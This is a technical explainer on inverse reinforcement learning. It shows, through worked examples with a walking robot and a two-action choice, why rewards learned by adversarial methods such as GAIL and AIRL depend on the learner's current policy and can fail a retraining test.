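# Rewards from inverse reinforcement learning that depend on the learner's current policy

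## What does it mean for a learned reward to follow the learner?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from examples of a task done well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Since 2016, many IRL methods have trained the reward alongside an imitator. In these adversarial methods, the reward often ends up measuring how the demonstrator differs from the imitator at that moment. Its values therefore shift as the imitator changes, and another imitator that trains on it later can learn the wrong behaviour.

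A two-legged robot that learns to walk from recordings can illustrate the basic terms. At each instant the robot is in a *state* (its joint angles, its speed, the height of its torso) and takes an *action* (the torques at its motors). A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and a policy's *return* is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. The *expert* is the person or system whose walking was recorded, and the *learner* is the policy in training. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the formal version, a Markov decision process, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The same terms apply to language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*,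 Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and point out that the problem doesn't come with a reward.

A policy's *visitation distribution* describes how often it reaches each state, or each state and action. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) calls the state-action version the occupancy measure and defines it as ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), the probability of taking action a in state s multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to s. The policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) times the reward over all states and actions. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the same policy as the expert.

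Walking suits IRL because, as Gleave and Toyer note of both walking and driving, people perform it easily but would struggle to write a reward for it. If the goal were only to copy the behaviour, the robot could skip rewards and fit a policy to the recorded actions, a method called behavioural cloning. The argument for recovering the reward is that it can be reused. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They offered this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning rather than a finding, but it has held up as a motive for recovering rewards.

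Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, quote the line and illustrate it with drivers on a road network. If the network has 1,000 junctions with four roads out of each, a policy for reaching one destination needs 4,000 numbers, and policies for every destination need four million. A single reward over the roads needs 4,000, and a planner can use it to find routes to any destination. For the robot, the hope is that a reward inferred from one machine's walk could train a machine with longer legs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe learning a reward as asking "why" the expert behaves in a certain way instead of "how".

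### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is the model for most of what came later. It borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fake samples while a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the learner takes the place of the network that makes the fakes. Training starts from a random policy and a set of expert recordings, and then repeats four steps:

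1. The learner acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the states and actions that result.
2. The discriminator takes a training step towards separating the expert's behaviour from the learner's.
3. The algorithm converts the discriminator's output into a reward. If D(s, a) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to "expert", a common conversion, which *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives, is r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a)).
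4. The learner takes a reinforcement-learning step that raises its return under this reward.

With that conversion, behaviour that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be the expert's earns 0.11, behaviour at 50% earns 0.69, and behaviour at 90% earns 2.30. (Ho and Ermon label things the other way round: their D is the probability of "learner", and the policy minimises log D as a cost. The arithmetic comes out the same.)

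Older IRL methods trained the learner much more in each round. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for the robot might include forward speed and torso height. Each round fully solves the reinforcement learning problem for the current weights, then slightly raises the weight of each feature that the expert shows more of than the resulting policy does, and slightly lowers the weight of each feature that the expert shows less of. The weights therefore accumulate the corrections from every round. Once the policy matches the expert, the corrections are zero and the weights stop changing. The matching policy in that round came from fully solving the reinforcement learning problem with the final reward.

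Ho and Ermon wrote that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms need an enormous amount of computation because they run reinforcement learning in an inner loop. They asked why anyone who wants a policy should have to learn a cost function, and proposed GAIL, which doesn't guarantee anything about the reward. According to Sapora and colleagues, taking small policy steps greatly reduces the interaction with the environment needed in each round, but removes the guarantee that a policy trained from scratch on the recovered reward will perform like the expert.

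### Guiding a learner and stating an aim

A learned reward can guide the current learner by scoring behaviour so that the next training step brings the learner closer to the expert. It can also represent what the expert wants, in a form that anyone could later use for training. Successful imitation requires only the guidance. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved something close to this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, well before adversarial methods existed. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

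An example with invented numbers shows how the two jobs differ. Suppose the walking expert strides 90% of the time, shuffles 10% of the time (when it sets off or turns) and never lies on the ground. The discriminator receives as input only which of these the robot is doing, and it is as accurate as possible, so D is the expert's share of the combined visits to each state.

| | On the ground | Shuffling | Striding |
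|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Early learner's time | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Reward, trained against early learner | 0 | 0.69 | 2.94 |
| Late learner's time | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Reward, trained against late learner | no data | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The reward learned against the early learner ranks the three states as any sensible designer would, with striding above shuffling. The late learner strides slightly too much, so the reward learned against it ranks shuffling above striding. This reward guides the late learner correctly. The expert earns 0.71 per moment on average and the late learner 0.69, so the learner can earn more by shuffling a little more, and a small step in that direction brings it closer to the expert. But the same reward is useless as a statement of what walking is for, because a new policy that maximised it would shuffle all the time and earn 1.10 per moment,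 more than the expert.

The reward for lying on the ground may matter even more, because a robot with a newly initialised policy spends most of its time there. Neither the expert nor the learner late in training ever lies on the ground, so no data constrain the reward that a neural network assigns to that state.

In real training, the discriminator's data did include robots on the ground, many rounds earlier. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that this does not help much because of catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks tend to lose old skills abruptly when they train on new data. The discriminator's classification problem changes each round as the learner changes. By the last round, it separates the expert from the latest learner and gives roughly correct rewards to policies not too far from that learner.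 A random policy is very far from it, so the final discriminator may be unable to distinguish the random policy's behaviour from the expert's, and may reward it as if it were the expert's.

An adversarial reward can change for reasons other than the learner's progress. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examined Adversarial Motion Priors, an adversarial method for learning movement from motion recordings, by pausing the policy and continuing to train the discriminator. It reports that the discriminator's predictions had high variance and the reward was not smooth. Because the policy was paused, any change in the reward came from the discriminator's training. A change in the reward during training is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the reward depends on the learner.

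If an adversarial reward is reliable only near the learner it was trained against, one precaution is to keep the policy nearby. A *KL penalty* does this by subtracting from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. GAIL uses a related constraint, which limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the one just before it. Because that reference moves with the learner, the limit slows the learner without confining it to any region, whereas a penalty towards a fixed reference keeps pulling it back to the same place. Neither method makes the learned reward more reliable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* acknowledges that a KL constraint may reduce the harm from an unstable reward, but considers it a poor remedy.

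### The retraining test

Researchers can directly test whether a reward still works without the learner it was trained with. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran each IRL method to the end, kept the finished reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch to convergence. They then reported the new policy's return under the true reward, which none of the methods had seen, as a fraction of the expert's return. A *stationary reward* is a single fixed function that passes this *retraining test* by leading a newly trained policy to the expert's behaviour. Ni and colleagues hold that adversarial imitation learning does not produce a stationary reward, which is why its users discard the reward after training.

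The new learner has to start from a random policy because a copy of the old learner already behaves much like the expert and could score well for a while on almost any reward, including a constant one. A random policy falls over at first and has to learn to walk from the finished reward alone. As it learns, it passes through states that the old learner had long stopped visiting by late in its training.

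The test also needs a true reward to score against, and a recording of a person walking does not come with one. Experimenters get round this by using simulations. Ni and colleagues made their experts by running reinforcement learning on each simulated task until it converged, then used the known reward only for scoring. The evidence therefore comes mostly from settings where IRL was unnecessary because the reward was already known. This is probably unavoidable, but it means that anyone who applies IRL to human behaviour has to take the learned reward's quality partly on trust. Researchers can run the test in the original environment or in an altered one, with different limb lengths for example. The original environment is the easier case, and Sapora and colleagues found that conventional IRL rewards fail even there.

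### Why this is not the usual ambiguity of IRL

An older and better-known problem with IRL is that many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gleave and Toyer divide the differences among these rewards into harmless and harmful ones. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Harmful differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

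*Potential-based shaping* belongs to the harmless part. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is the robot's distance from its starting point, the extra term rewards steps forward and penalizes steps back. Over a long run, the added terms cancel in sequence and leave only an amount that depends on the starting state. No policy can influence that state, so the best policy stays the same. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh state the full theorem, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999: a shaping term preserves the optimal policy if and only if it has this form.

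Luo and colleagues separate the two problems by what the reward depends on. A shaped reward can depend on the environment's dynamics. If it takes only the state and action as inputs, its shaping has to rely on an implicit prediction of the next state. When the robot's legs become longer, that prediction is wrong and the shaping terms no longer cancel, though the reward remains sound on the original robot. A policy-dependent reward depends on a particular learner, so it can fail even on the original robot in the original room.

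Ambiguity also exists before there is any learner, because the expert's behaviour and the environment determine a set of rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the difficulty is choosing among them. The reward trained against the late learner in the table has a different problem, which no rule for choosing among those rewards would fix. It is outside the set, because constant shuffling scores higher than the expert under it.

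In practice, a poorly shaped reward can look like a policy-dependent one. Sapora and colleagues point out that IRL objectives don't distinguish between rewards that differ only in shaping, so even a reward with the right best policy may give an untrained learner so little useful signal that training on it takes an enormous amount of interaction. If an experimenter stops early, both kinds of reward fail the retraining test. More training or a better shaping term can help a learner with a poorly shaped reward, but not with a reward whose best policy is to shuffle.

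## Why does the theory of GANs predict this behaviour?

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way to produce realistic samples, such as images. A generator network produces the samples, and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real data. They proved that when both networks are optimal, the generator matches the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample. This works well for producing images, because only the generator is needed after training. In adversarial imitation learning, however, the discriminator supplies the reward, so at this optimum the reward is the same everywhere.

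In Ho and Ermon's version, the learner's occupancy measure corresponds to the generator's distribution and the expert's to the real data. A GAN updates its generator by backpropagating through the discriminator, but a learner acts through an environment that the algorithm cannot differentiate. The discriminator therefore provides a reward for each step, which reinforcement learning tries to maximise.

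### The optimal discriminator

Let x be a state-action pair, and let p_E(x) and p_L(x) be the shares of their time that the expert and the learner spend on it. (These are the occupancy measures, rescaled to sum to one.) Training pushes the discriminator to maximise

V = Σₓ [ p_E(x) · ln D(x) + p_L(x) · ln(1 − D(x)) ].

The first term is larger when D is high on the expert's behaviour, and the second when D is low on the learner's. If D can take any value at each x independently, each term of the sum has its own maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_E(x)/D(x) = p_L(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

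D*(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_L(x)).

The walking example used this formula to set D to the expert's share of the combined visits. Where neither the expert nor the learner goes, both terms are zero, so all values of D are equally good.

A classifier network usually computes an unbounded number, the *logit*, and then squashes it into a probability. The logit equals ln(D/(1 − D)), so for the optimal discriminator it is

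ℓ(x) = ln p_E(x) − ln p_L(x),

the logarithm of the density ratio. The first term depends only on the expert and the environment. The second depends on the learner, and it changes with every policy update. So a discriminator with unlimited data and no errors at all still produces a policy-dependent reward.

The learner nevertheless improves. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that substituting D* into V gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus ln 4. The learner tries to reduce this divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are equal. If the learner does x slightly more often, V changes at the rate ln(1 − D*(x)). (The resulting change in D* has no first-order effect on V, because D* already maximises V.) GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is this rate with the sign reversed, so it measures how quickly the divergence would fall if the learner did more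 of x from its current policy. At the minimum, no change of policy reduces the divergence further, and if the learner overshoots, the direction that reduces it reverses. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function". It is still standard to describe GAIL as divergence minimisation. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) does so, with an added term for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are.

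### An example with two actions

Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, and the expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%. The table shows the optimal discriminator's output and the log-ratio reward for three learners.

| Learner's choices (A / B) | D* for A / B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0.80 / 0.20 | +1.39 | −1.39 | A |
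| 80% / 20% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 95% / 5% | 0.46 / 0.80 | −0.17 | +1.39 | B |

The expert is the same in all three rows. A gets the higher reward in the first row because the learner uses A less than the expert does, and B gets the higher reward in the last row because the learner overuses A. If a learner's use of A drifts back and forth across 80% during training, the ranking reverses at each crossing.

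A new policy trained to maximise the last row's reward, now frozen, would choose B every time, although the expert chooses B only one time in five. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which discourages policies from choosing the same action every time. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so it chooses A 17% of the time. The same calculation gives 94% A for the first row and 50% for the middle one, so none of the three rewards reproduces the expert's 80%. A reward trained against a learner that chose A and B equally often would give 80%, because ln p_L would be the same for both actions and wouldn't affect their relative probabilities.

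When there are many states, one part of the log-ratio compares how often the expert and the learner reach a state, and the other part compares what they do there. The reward for an action can therefore change even if the learner's behaviour in that state doesn't. For example, when a robot gets better at standing up, it reaches the middle of a stride more often, so the reward for everything it does in mid-stride falls.

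### From classifier output to reward

Algorithms differ in how they turn the discriminator's output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) treat this conversion as a separate design choice from the estimate of the density ratio. They compare four existing conversions with a fifth they found by automated search. The two right-hand columns below show the results of applying each one to the two-action example.

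| Method | Reward | Value when learner matches expert | A / B for the 95% / 5% learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −ln(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.61 / 1.61 |
| AIRL | ln D − ln(1 − D) = ℓ | 0 | −0.17 / 1.39 |
| GAIL-heuristic | ln D | −0.69 | −0.78 / −0.22 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · e^ℓ | 0 | 0.14 / −5.55 |
| DAIL (discovered) | ½ · D · (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.75 |

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) introduced FAIRL in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. Unlike the other methods in this example, FAIRL gives a higher reward for the action that the learner already overuses. It also did poorly in both sets of test environments used by Chirra and colleagues, who think this is probably because its penalties grow without limit.

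Every conversion in the table computes the reward from the density ratio alone. When the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1 for every behaviour, so every formula gives a constant reward. Fu and colleagues gave this as their reason for calling GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, GAIL's constant reward adds up to 693 whether the robot walks or lies on the ground, so every policy is optimal.

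If an episode can end early, the constant does matter. Suppose a fall ends the episode. At 0.69 per step, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 693 and one that falls after 50 collects about 35, so a new policy learns to stay up even though the reward contains no information about the expert's walk. At −0.69 per step, the best plan is to fall at once. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observed that GAIL's positive reward had worked well in environments that call for a survival bonus, while the negative version, ln D, cannot represent one. But in tasks with a goal, a learner with positive rewards may loop forever to collect more instead of finishing, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out. A retraining test therefore needs episodes of fixed length, or at least a constant reward as a control. Chirra and colleagues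 fixed the length for their simulated robots but not for MinAtar, a set of miniature arcade games, because fixed-length episodes hurt performance badly there. AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did badly on MinAtar, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that the two methods' mostly negative rewards taught the learners to end the game early.

To find the fifth conversion, Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write candidate formulas as code and recombine the better ones. They trained a learner with each of 200 candidates and scored it by the distance between its behaviour and the expert's. On the game used for the search, the best candidate cut that distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the learner's normalised score by 12.5%. They attribute the improvement to how the formula treats behaviour with a log-ratio near −2, which they associate with almost random policies. GAIL still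 gives this behaviour a reward of about 0.13, while the discovered formula gives it 0.002. The choice of conversion therefore makes a real difference to how well the reward guides a learner during training, but it doesn't solve the problem that arises once the learner matches the expert, when the new formula gives everything a reward of 0.25.

### Making the discriminator keep its ranking

Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked whether a discriminator could still tell common samples from rare ones once the generator had matched the data. In an ordinary GAN it can't. They suppose that the two distributions match but the discriminator still rates some samples as more real than others. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so it shifts towards the higher-rated samples and breaks the match. The match is therefore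 stable only if the discriminator rates all samples equally. In the two-action example, a learner at 80% that still earned more for A would go on to 85%.

Their remedy is to give the generator a second signal that cancels the first. They replace the classifier with a cost function c(x), which can be any real number, and add a term K that depends only on the generator's distribution. With expert and learner in place of data and generator, the objective is

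max over c, min over p_L: Σₓ p_L(x) c(x) − Σₓ p_E(x) c(x) + K(p_L).

At the match, the learner must have no way to lower this by moving a little probability from one behaviour to another. That requires c(x) plus the derivative of K with respect to p_L(x) to be the same for every x that the expert produces. If K is the negative entropy, Σₓ p_L(x) ln p_L(x), the derivative is ln p_L(x) + 1, and p_L equals p_E at the match, so

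c*(x) = −ln p_E(x) + constant.

The reward is −c*, which equals ln p_E(x) up to a constant and no longer contains p_L. In the example, A's reward is −0.22 and B's is −1.61. A policy trained from scratch on these rewards with an entropy bonus of weight 1 chooses A exactly 80% of the time. Without the bonus it would always choose A, so anyone reusing the reward also needs to keep the entropy term. Setting K to half the sum of squared probabilities instead makes the reward p_E itself, and a constant K makes the discriminator flat again.

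Dai and colleagues show that adding the entropy term while keeping the GAN's classifier fails, because the best classifier for any given learner is still a function of the density ratio. It can rank behaviours at the end of training only if the learner has failed to match the expert. Suppose the learner in the example trains on the log-ratio reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. It settles at 67% A, where the log-ratios are +0.18 for A and −0.51 for B. The reward now consistently ranks A above B, but the learner no longer imitates the expert properly. The cost function c in the new objective is less constrained, because the first two sums cancel for any c once the distributions match, leaving K to determine it.

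Ho and Ermon's theory already contained an entropy term, but in their experiments they set its weight to zero on every task but one. Dai and colleagues credit them with the underlying mathematics, while noting that they analysed only the policy and not the reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proposed another way to stop the reward from depending on the learner's policy, by giving the discriminator the learner's probabilities as an input.

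Dai and colleagues tested their method on artificial data whose true distribution they knew. They trained four models on clusters of points in a plane, and all four learned to generate good samples. The ordinary GAN and the version with a constant K ended with flat discriminators inside the data, as the theory predicts. To measure how much the discriminators had retained about the distribution, they converted each one into a probability distribution and computed its KL divergence from the true one, where zero means a perfect match. For four equal clusters, the ordinary GAN scored 2.06 and the better of the two entropy methods scored 0.12. For two clusters holding 90% and 10% of the points, the scores were 2.50 and 0.33. The gain was smaller on a pair of spirals, 1.09 against 0.40, and the other entropy method did better there.

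The entropy of a neural network's output is hard to compute, so both methods approximate it, and a bad approximation can undo the benefit. On the 90/10 data, the method that had done better on the spirals gave the better rating to the rarer cluster. This is a bad sign for rewards, since a policy trained on such a rating would favour what the expert seldom does. The theory itself also has a limitation. For anything that never occurs in the data, the optimal cost can equal the formula's value or exceed it by any amount, so a reward of this kind might not penalise lying on the ground. Dai and colleagues also worked with points and images, where a sample is a single object, and did not train a policy on the result.

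### What undertrained discriminators change

The proof that a GAN converges assumes networks flexible enough to represent any function, a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every generator step, and updates that act directly on the generator's distribution. Ghasemipour and colleagues also need an optimal discriminator at each iteration for a broader family of imitation methods. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the convergence results do not apply to it. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that training the discriminator fully would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. In their experiments, the discriminator took one step for each generator step.

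Overfitting is a serious concern in imitation because recordings of experts are scarce. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, most of the expert's state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings. A discriminator with enough capacity could memorise the recorded pairs and reject everything else, including things the expert would have done. Practitioners prevent this with regularisation, such as a penalty on outputs that change steeply between similar inputs, but the reward then also depends on the regulariser. Chirra and colleagues trained GAIL on three MinAtar games under five settings, scoring a random policy as 0 and the expert as 1. The average score ranged from 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the discriminator's weights, to 0.85 with no regularisation. If every discriminator had computed the exact density ratio, the five scores should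 have been about the same.

A discriminator that takes only a few gradient steps per round also lags behind the learner's current policy. Its weights still partly reflect earlier policies, so it compares the expert with something like a blend of recent policies, as it would by design if it were trained from a replay buffer.

When the learner is still very bad, an undertrained discriminator may work better than an optimal one. The expert never lies on the ground, so the optimal discriminator D* is zero for every position on the ground, and GAIL gives the same zero reward to a robot that lies flat and to one that has pushed itself halfway up. An undertrained discriminator may still distinguish the two, since a smooth function tends to give slightly higher scores to positions that look more like the expert's. Ni and colleagues had a related problem with their own method, which had little to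 learn from when the learner was far from the expert, so they mixed expert trajectories into the calculation to speed it up.

Measurements from real training fit the theory only loosely. The log-ratio, averaged over the learner's behaviour, equals minus the KL divergence of the learner from the expert, so it should be negative until the two match. In the two-action example, it is −0.83 for the learner at 20% A and −0.09 for the learner at 95%. Chirra and colleagues plotted the log-ratios their discriminators estimated during training and found most of them between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2. The sign agrees with the theory, but the values come from the whole of training, so they can't show how flat the reward had become by the end.

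The reward probably never becomes perfectly flat. As the learner approaches the expert, the true log-ratios shrink towards zero, but the discriminator's errors need not. For example, in a recording of 50 decisions, about the length of one of Ho and Ermon's expert trajectories, an expert who chooses A 80% of the time will often choose it only 37 times, or 74%. If the learner matches the expert's true 80% rate exactly, a discriminator fitted to that recording gives A a reward of −0.08 and B +0.26. A new policy trained on this reward would learn to choose B because of sampling noise.

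## Does giving the discriminator the learner's probabilities solve the problem?

The optimal discriminator's logit depends on the learner only through ln p_L. Part of that term is known, because the learner can calculate the probability of each action it takes. If the discriminator receives that probability as an input, as Finn and colleagues proposed, it has to learn only the expert's part. This solves the problem in the two-action example. In tasks with many states, the version researchers use removes the learner's action probabilities from the reward, but the reward still depends on how often the learner visits each state.

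### The equivalence with maximum entropy IRL

Maximum entropy IRL assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ (a complete sequence of states and actions) with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where c is a cost, or negative reward, and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. Training looks for the cost that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The obstacle is Z, because nobody can list all the ways a robot might move. Guided cost learning, an IRL method from 2016, estimates Z by sampling. A policy generates trajectories with known probabilities q(τ), and the average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over those trajectories is the estimate. It is accurate only if the policy often produces low-cost trajectories, so the method also trains the policy to lower its cost while keeping its entropy high.

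This alternation between a cost and a policy resembles a GAN. Finn and colleagues showed that it is one, provided the discriminator has the form

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

This is the formula for the optimal discriminator, with the cost model standing in for the expert's distribution and the learner's known probability filled in. In code, the change amounts to subtracting ln q(τ) just before the final squashing function. The proof has three steps:

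1. Minimise the discriminator's loss with respect to Z. The best Z turns out to be the sampling estimate that guided cost learning uses.
2. With that Z, differentiate the loss with respect to the parameters of the cost, treating the sampling weights as constants. The result is the gradient that maximum entropy IRL follows.
3. Give the learner the loss ln(1 − D) − ln D. Substituting the formula for D turns this into c(τ) + ln q(τ) + ln Z. The learner cannot affect ln Z, so it minimises cost and maximises entropy, just as the sampling policy does.

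A trajectory's probability also includes an unknown factor from the environment's randomness. This factor is the same for the expert and the learner, so it cancels.

This discriminator is optimal when exp(−c(τ))/Z equals the expert's distribution, whatever the learner's policy is. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, as in GAIL, but the cost c(τ) still varies across trajectories.

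Finn and colleagues did not test the idea, but Fu and colleagues did in 2017. They found the whole-trajectory method ineffective on every task but the simplest, balancing a pendulum. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories gets only one training example from each, so 50 demonstrations gave it 50 examples of the expert, and it overfitted.

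### From trajectories to single steps

AIRL applies the same idea to one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π_L(a | s)).

Here f is the function the network learns and π_L is the learner's policy. The learner's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π_L(a | s). The average of −ln π_L over the learner's own actions is the entropy of its policy, so the learner in effect trains on f with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

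In the two-action example, the expert chooses A 80% of the time, and an optimal discriminator gives these values:

| Learner's choices (A / B) | f for A / B | −ln π_L for A / B | f − ln π_L for A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | −0.22 / −1.61 | 1.61 / 0.22 | +1.39 / −1.39 |
| 80% / 20% | −0.22 / −1.61 | 0.22 / 1.61 | 0 / 0 |
| 95% / 5% | −0.22 / −1.61 | 0.05 / 3.00 | −0.17 / +1.39 |

The last column is the log-ratio reward, which again reverses when the learner overshoots, but f stays at ln 0.8 and ln 0.2 throughout. AIRL therefore separates the reward that guides the current learner, f − ln π_L, from the term that describes the expert, f. Because f has the same values as Dai and colleagues' reward, a policy trained from scratch on f with the entropy bonus again matches the expert. Anyone who wants to reuse an AIRL reward has to save f, because f − ln π_L depends on the policy the learner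 had during training.

### The state visits that remain

With many states, the log-ratio also compares how often the expert and the learner reach each state. Setting AIRL's logit equal to it gives

f(s, a) − ln π_L(a | s) = ln [p_E(s) π_E(a | s)] − ln [p_L(s) π_L(a | s)].

The learner's action probability appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

f(s, a) = ln π_E(a | s) + ln [p_E(s) / p_L(s)].

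Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, write out this result and call the state ratio a correction term. The term disappears when the learner visits each state exactly as often as the expert does. Until then, f depends on the learner. The algorithm can't fill in p_L(s) as it filled in π_L(a | s), because state visits depend on the environment's unknown dynamics as well as on the policy. The whole-trajectory version has no such term, because the expert's and the learner's probabilities of a given trajectory differ only in the probabilities of the actions. AIRL's move to single steps therefore makes training practical but brings back some of the dependence on the learner.

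The walking robot shows how much the leftover term can matter. Suppose the expert switches from striding to shuffling with probability 1/45 at each striding step, and keeps shuffling with probability 80% at each shuffling step. It then shuffles 10% of the time, as in the earlier table. The late learner shuffles 5% of the time, so the state ratio adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to f at each shuffling step and subtracts 0.05 at each striding step. A new policy trained to convergence on this f, with the entropy bonus, would shuffle 98% of the time.

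Even when the learner closely matches the expert, a sizeable error remains. If the learner shuffled 9% of the time, the new policy would shuffle 26% of the time. The extra reward for shuffling would be only about 0.11, but the policy would receive it at every step it shuffled. It would also lose little by continuing to shuffle, since the expert usually continues too.

AIRL also doesn't help with states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, such as the ground late in training, because knowing what the learner would do there doesn't supply any samples. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, so they kept some older samples in the discriminator's training data.

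### Why the optimum is an advantage function

Suppose training succeeds completely and f equals ln π_E(a | s). In maximum entropy IRL, this is the expert's *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall prospects. Let V(s) be the reward and entropy that the expert can expect to collect from state s onwards. If the true reward r depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, then

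ln π_E(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, so f has the correct optimal policy in the training environment and passes the retraining test there. Passing means little, though, because such an f only restates the expert's policy. The logarithm of a policy learned by behavioural cloning would work equally well as a reward.

A shaped reward can fail when the environment changes, as in this example adapted from Fu and colleagues' proofs. An agent in a hallway can open a red door to a room worth +1 or a blue door to a room worth −1, and afterwards it returns to the hallway. A shaped reward that gives +1 for opening the red door and −1 for opening the blue one produces the same behaviour as the original reward. If someone swaps the rooms, an agent trained on the shaped reward still opens the red door and enters the room worth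 −1 every time.

A reward that depends only on the state cannot pay for opening a door. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that gives the right policy under every possible set of dynamics must depend on the state alone. But f itself can't be restricted in this way, because it has to match ln π_E, which differs between actions. AIRL therefore splits it:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

h is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving the reward in g. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant. The proof also needs a condition called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all the states. Without decomposability, there may be several ways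 to divide f between the current state and the next one.

The split deals with changed dynamics, but it does not remove the leftover state ratio. Before the learner matches the expert, the ratio is part of f, and it depends only on the current state. Repeating the same proof with the extra term gives

g(s) = r(s) + ln [p_E(s) / p_L(s)] + constant,

so the whole of the leftover term ends up in the part that the user keeps. A state-only AIRL reward can be sound under new leg lengths and still reflect the learner it was trained against.

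In Fu and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the restriction helped a great deal when the dynamics changed. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. That reward still produced optimal behaviour after the transitions were changed, while the state-action version did only slightly better than random. They also learned a reward from the ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward, while GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −59. The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which the original expert had never done, so the reward did contain some information about the aim.

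A state-only reward works less well when the task depends on actions, for instance if the expert is saving energy. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 at ordinary imitation with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. The gap was much smaller on the ant and negligible on a swimming robot.

### What AIRL optimises

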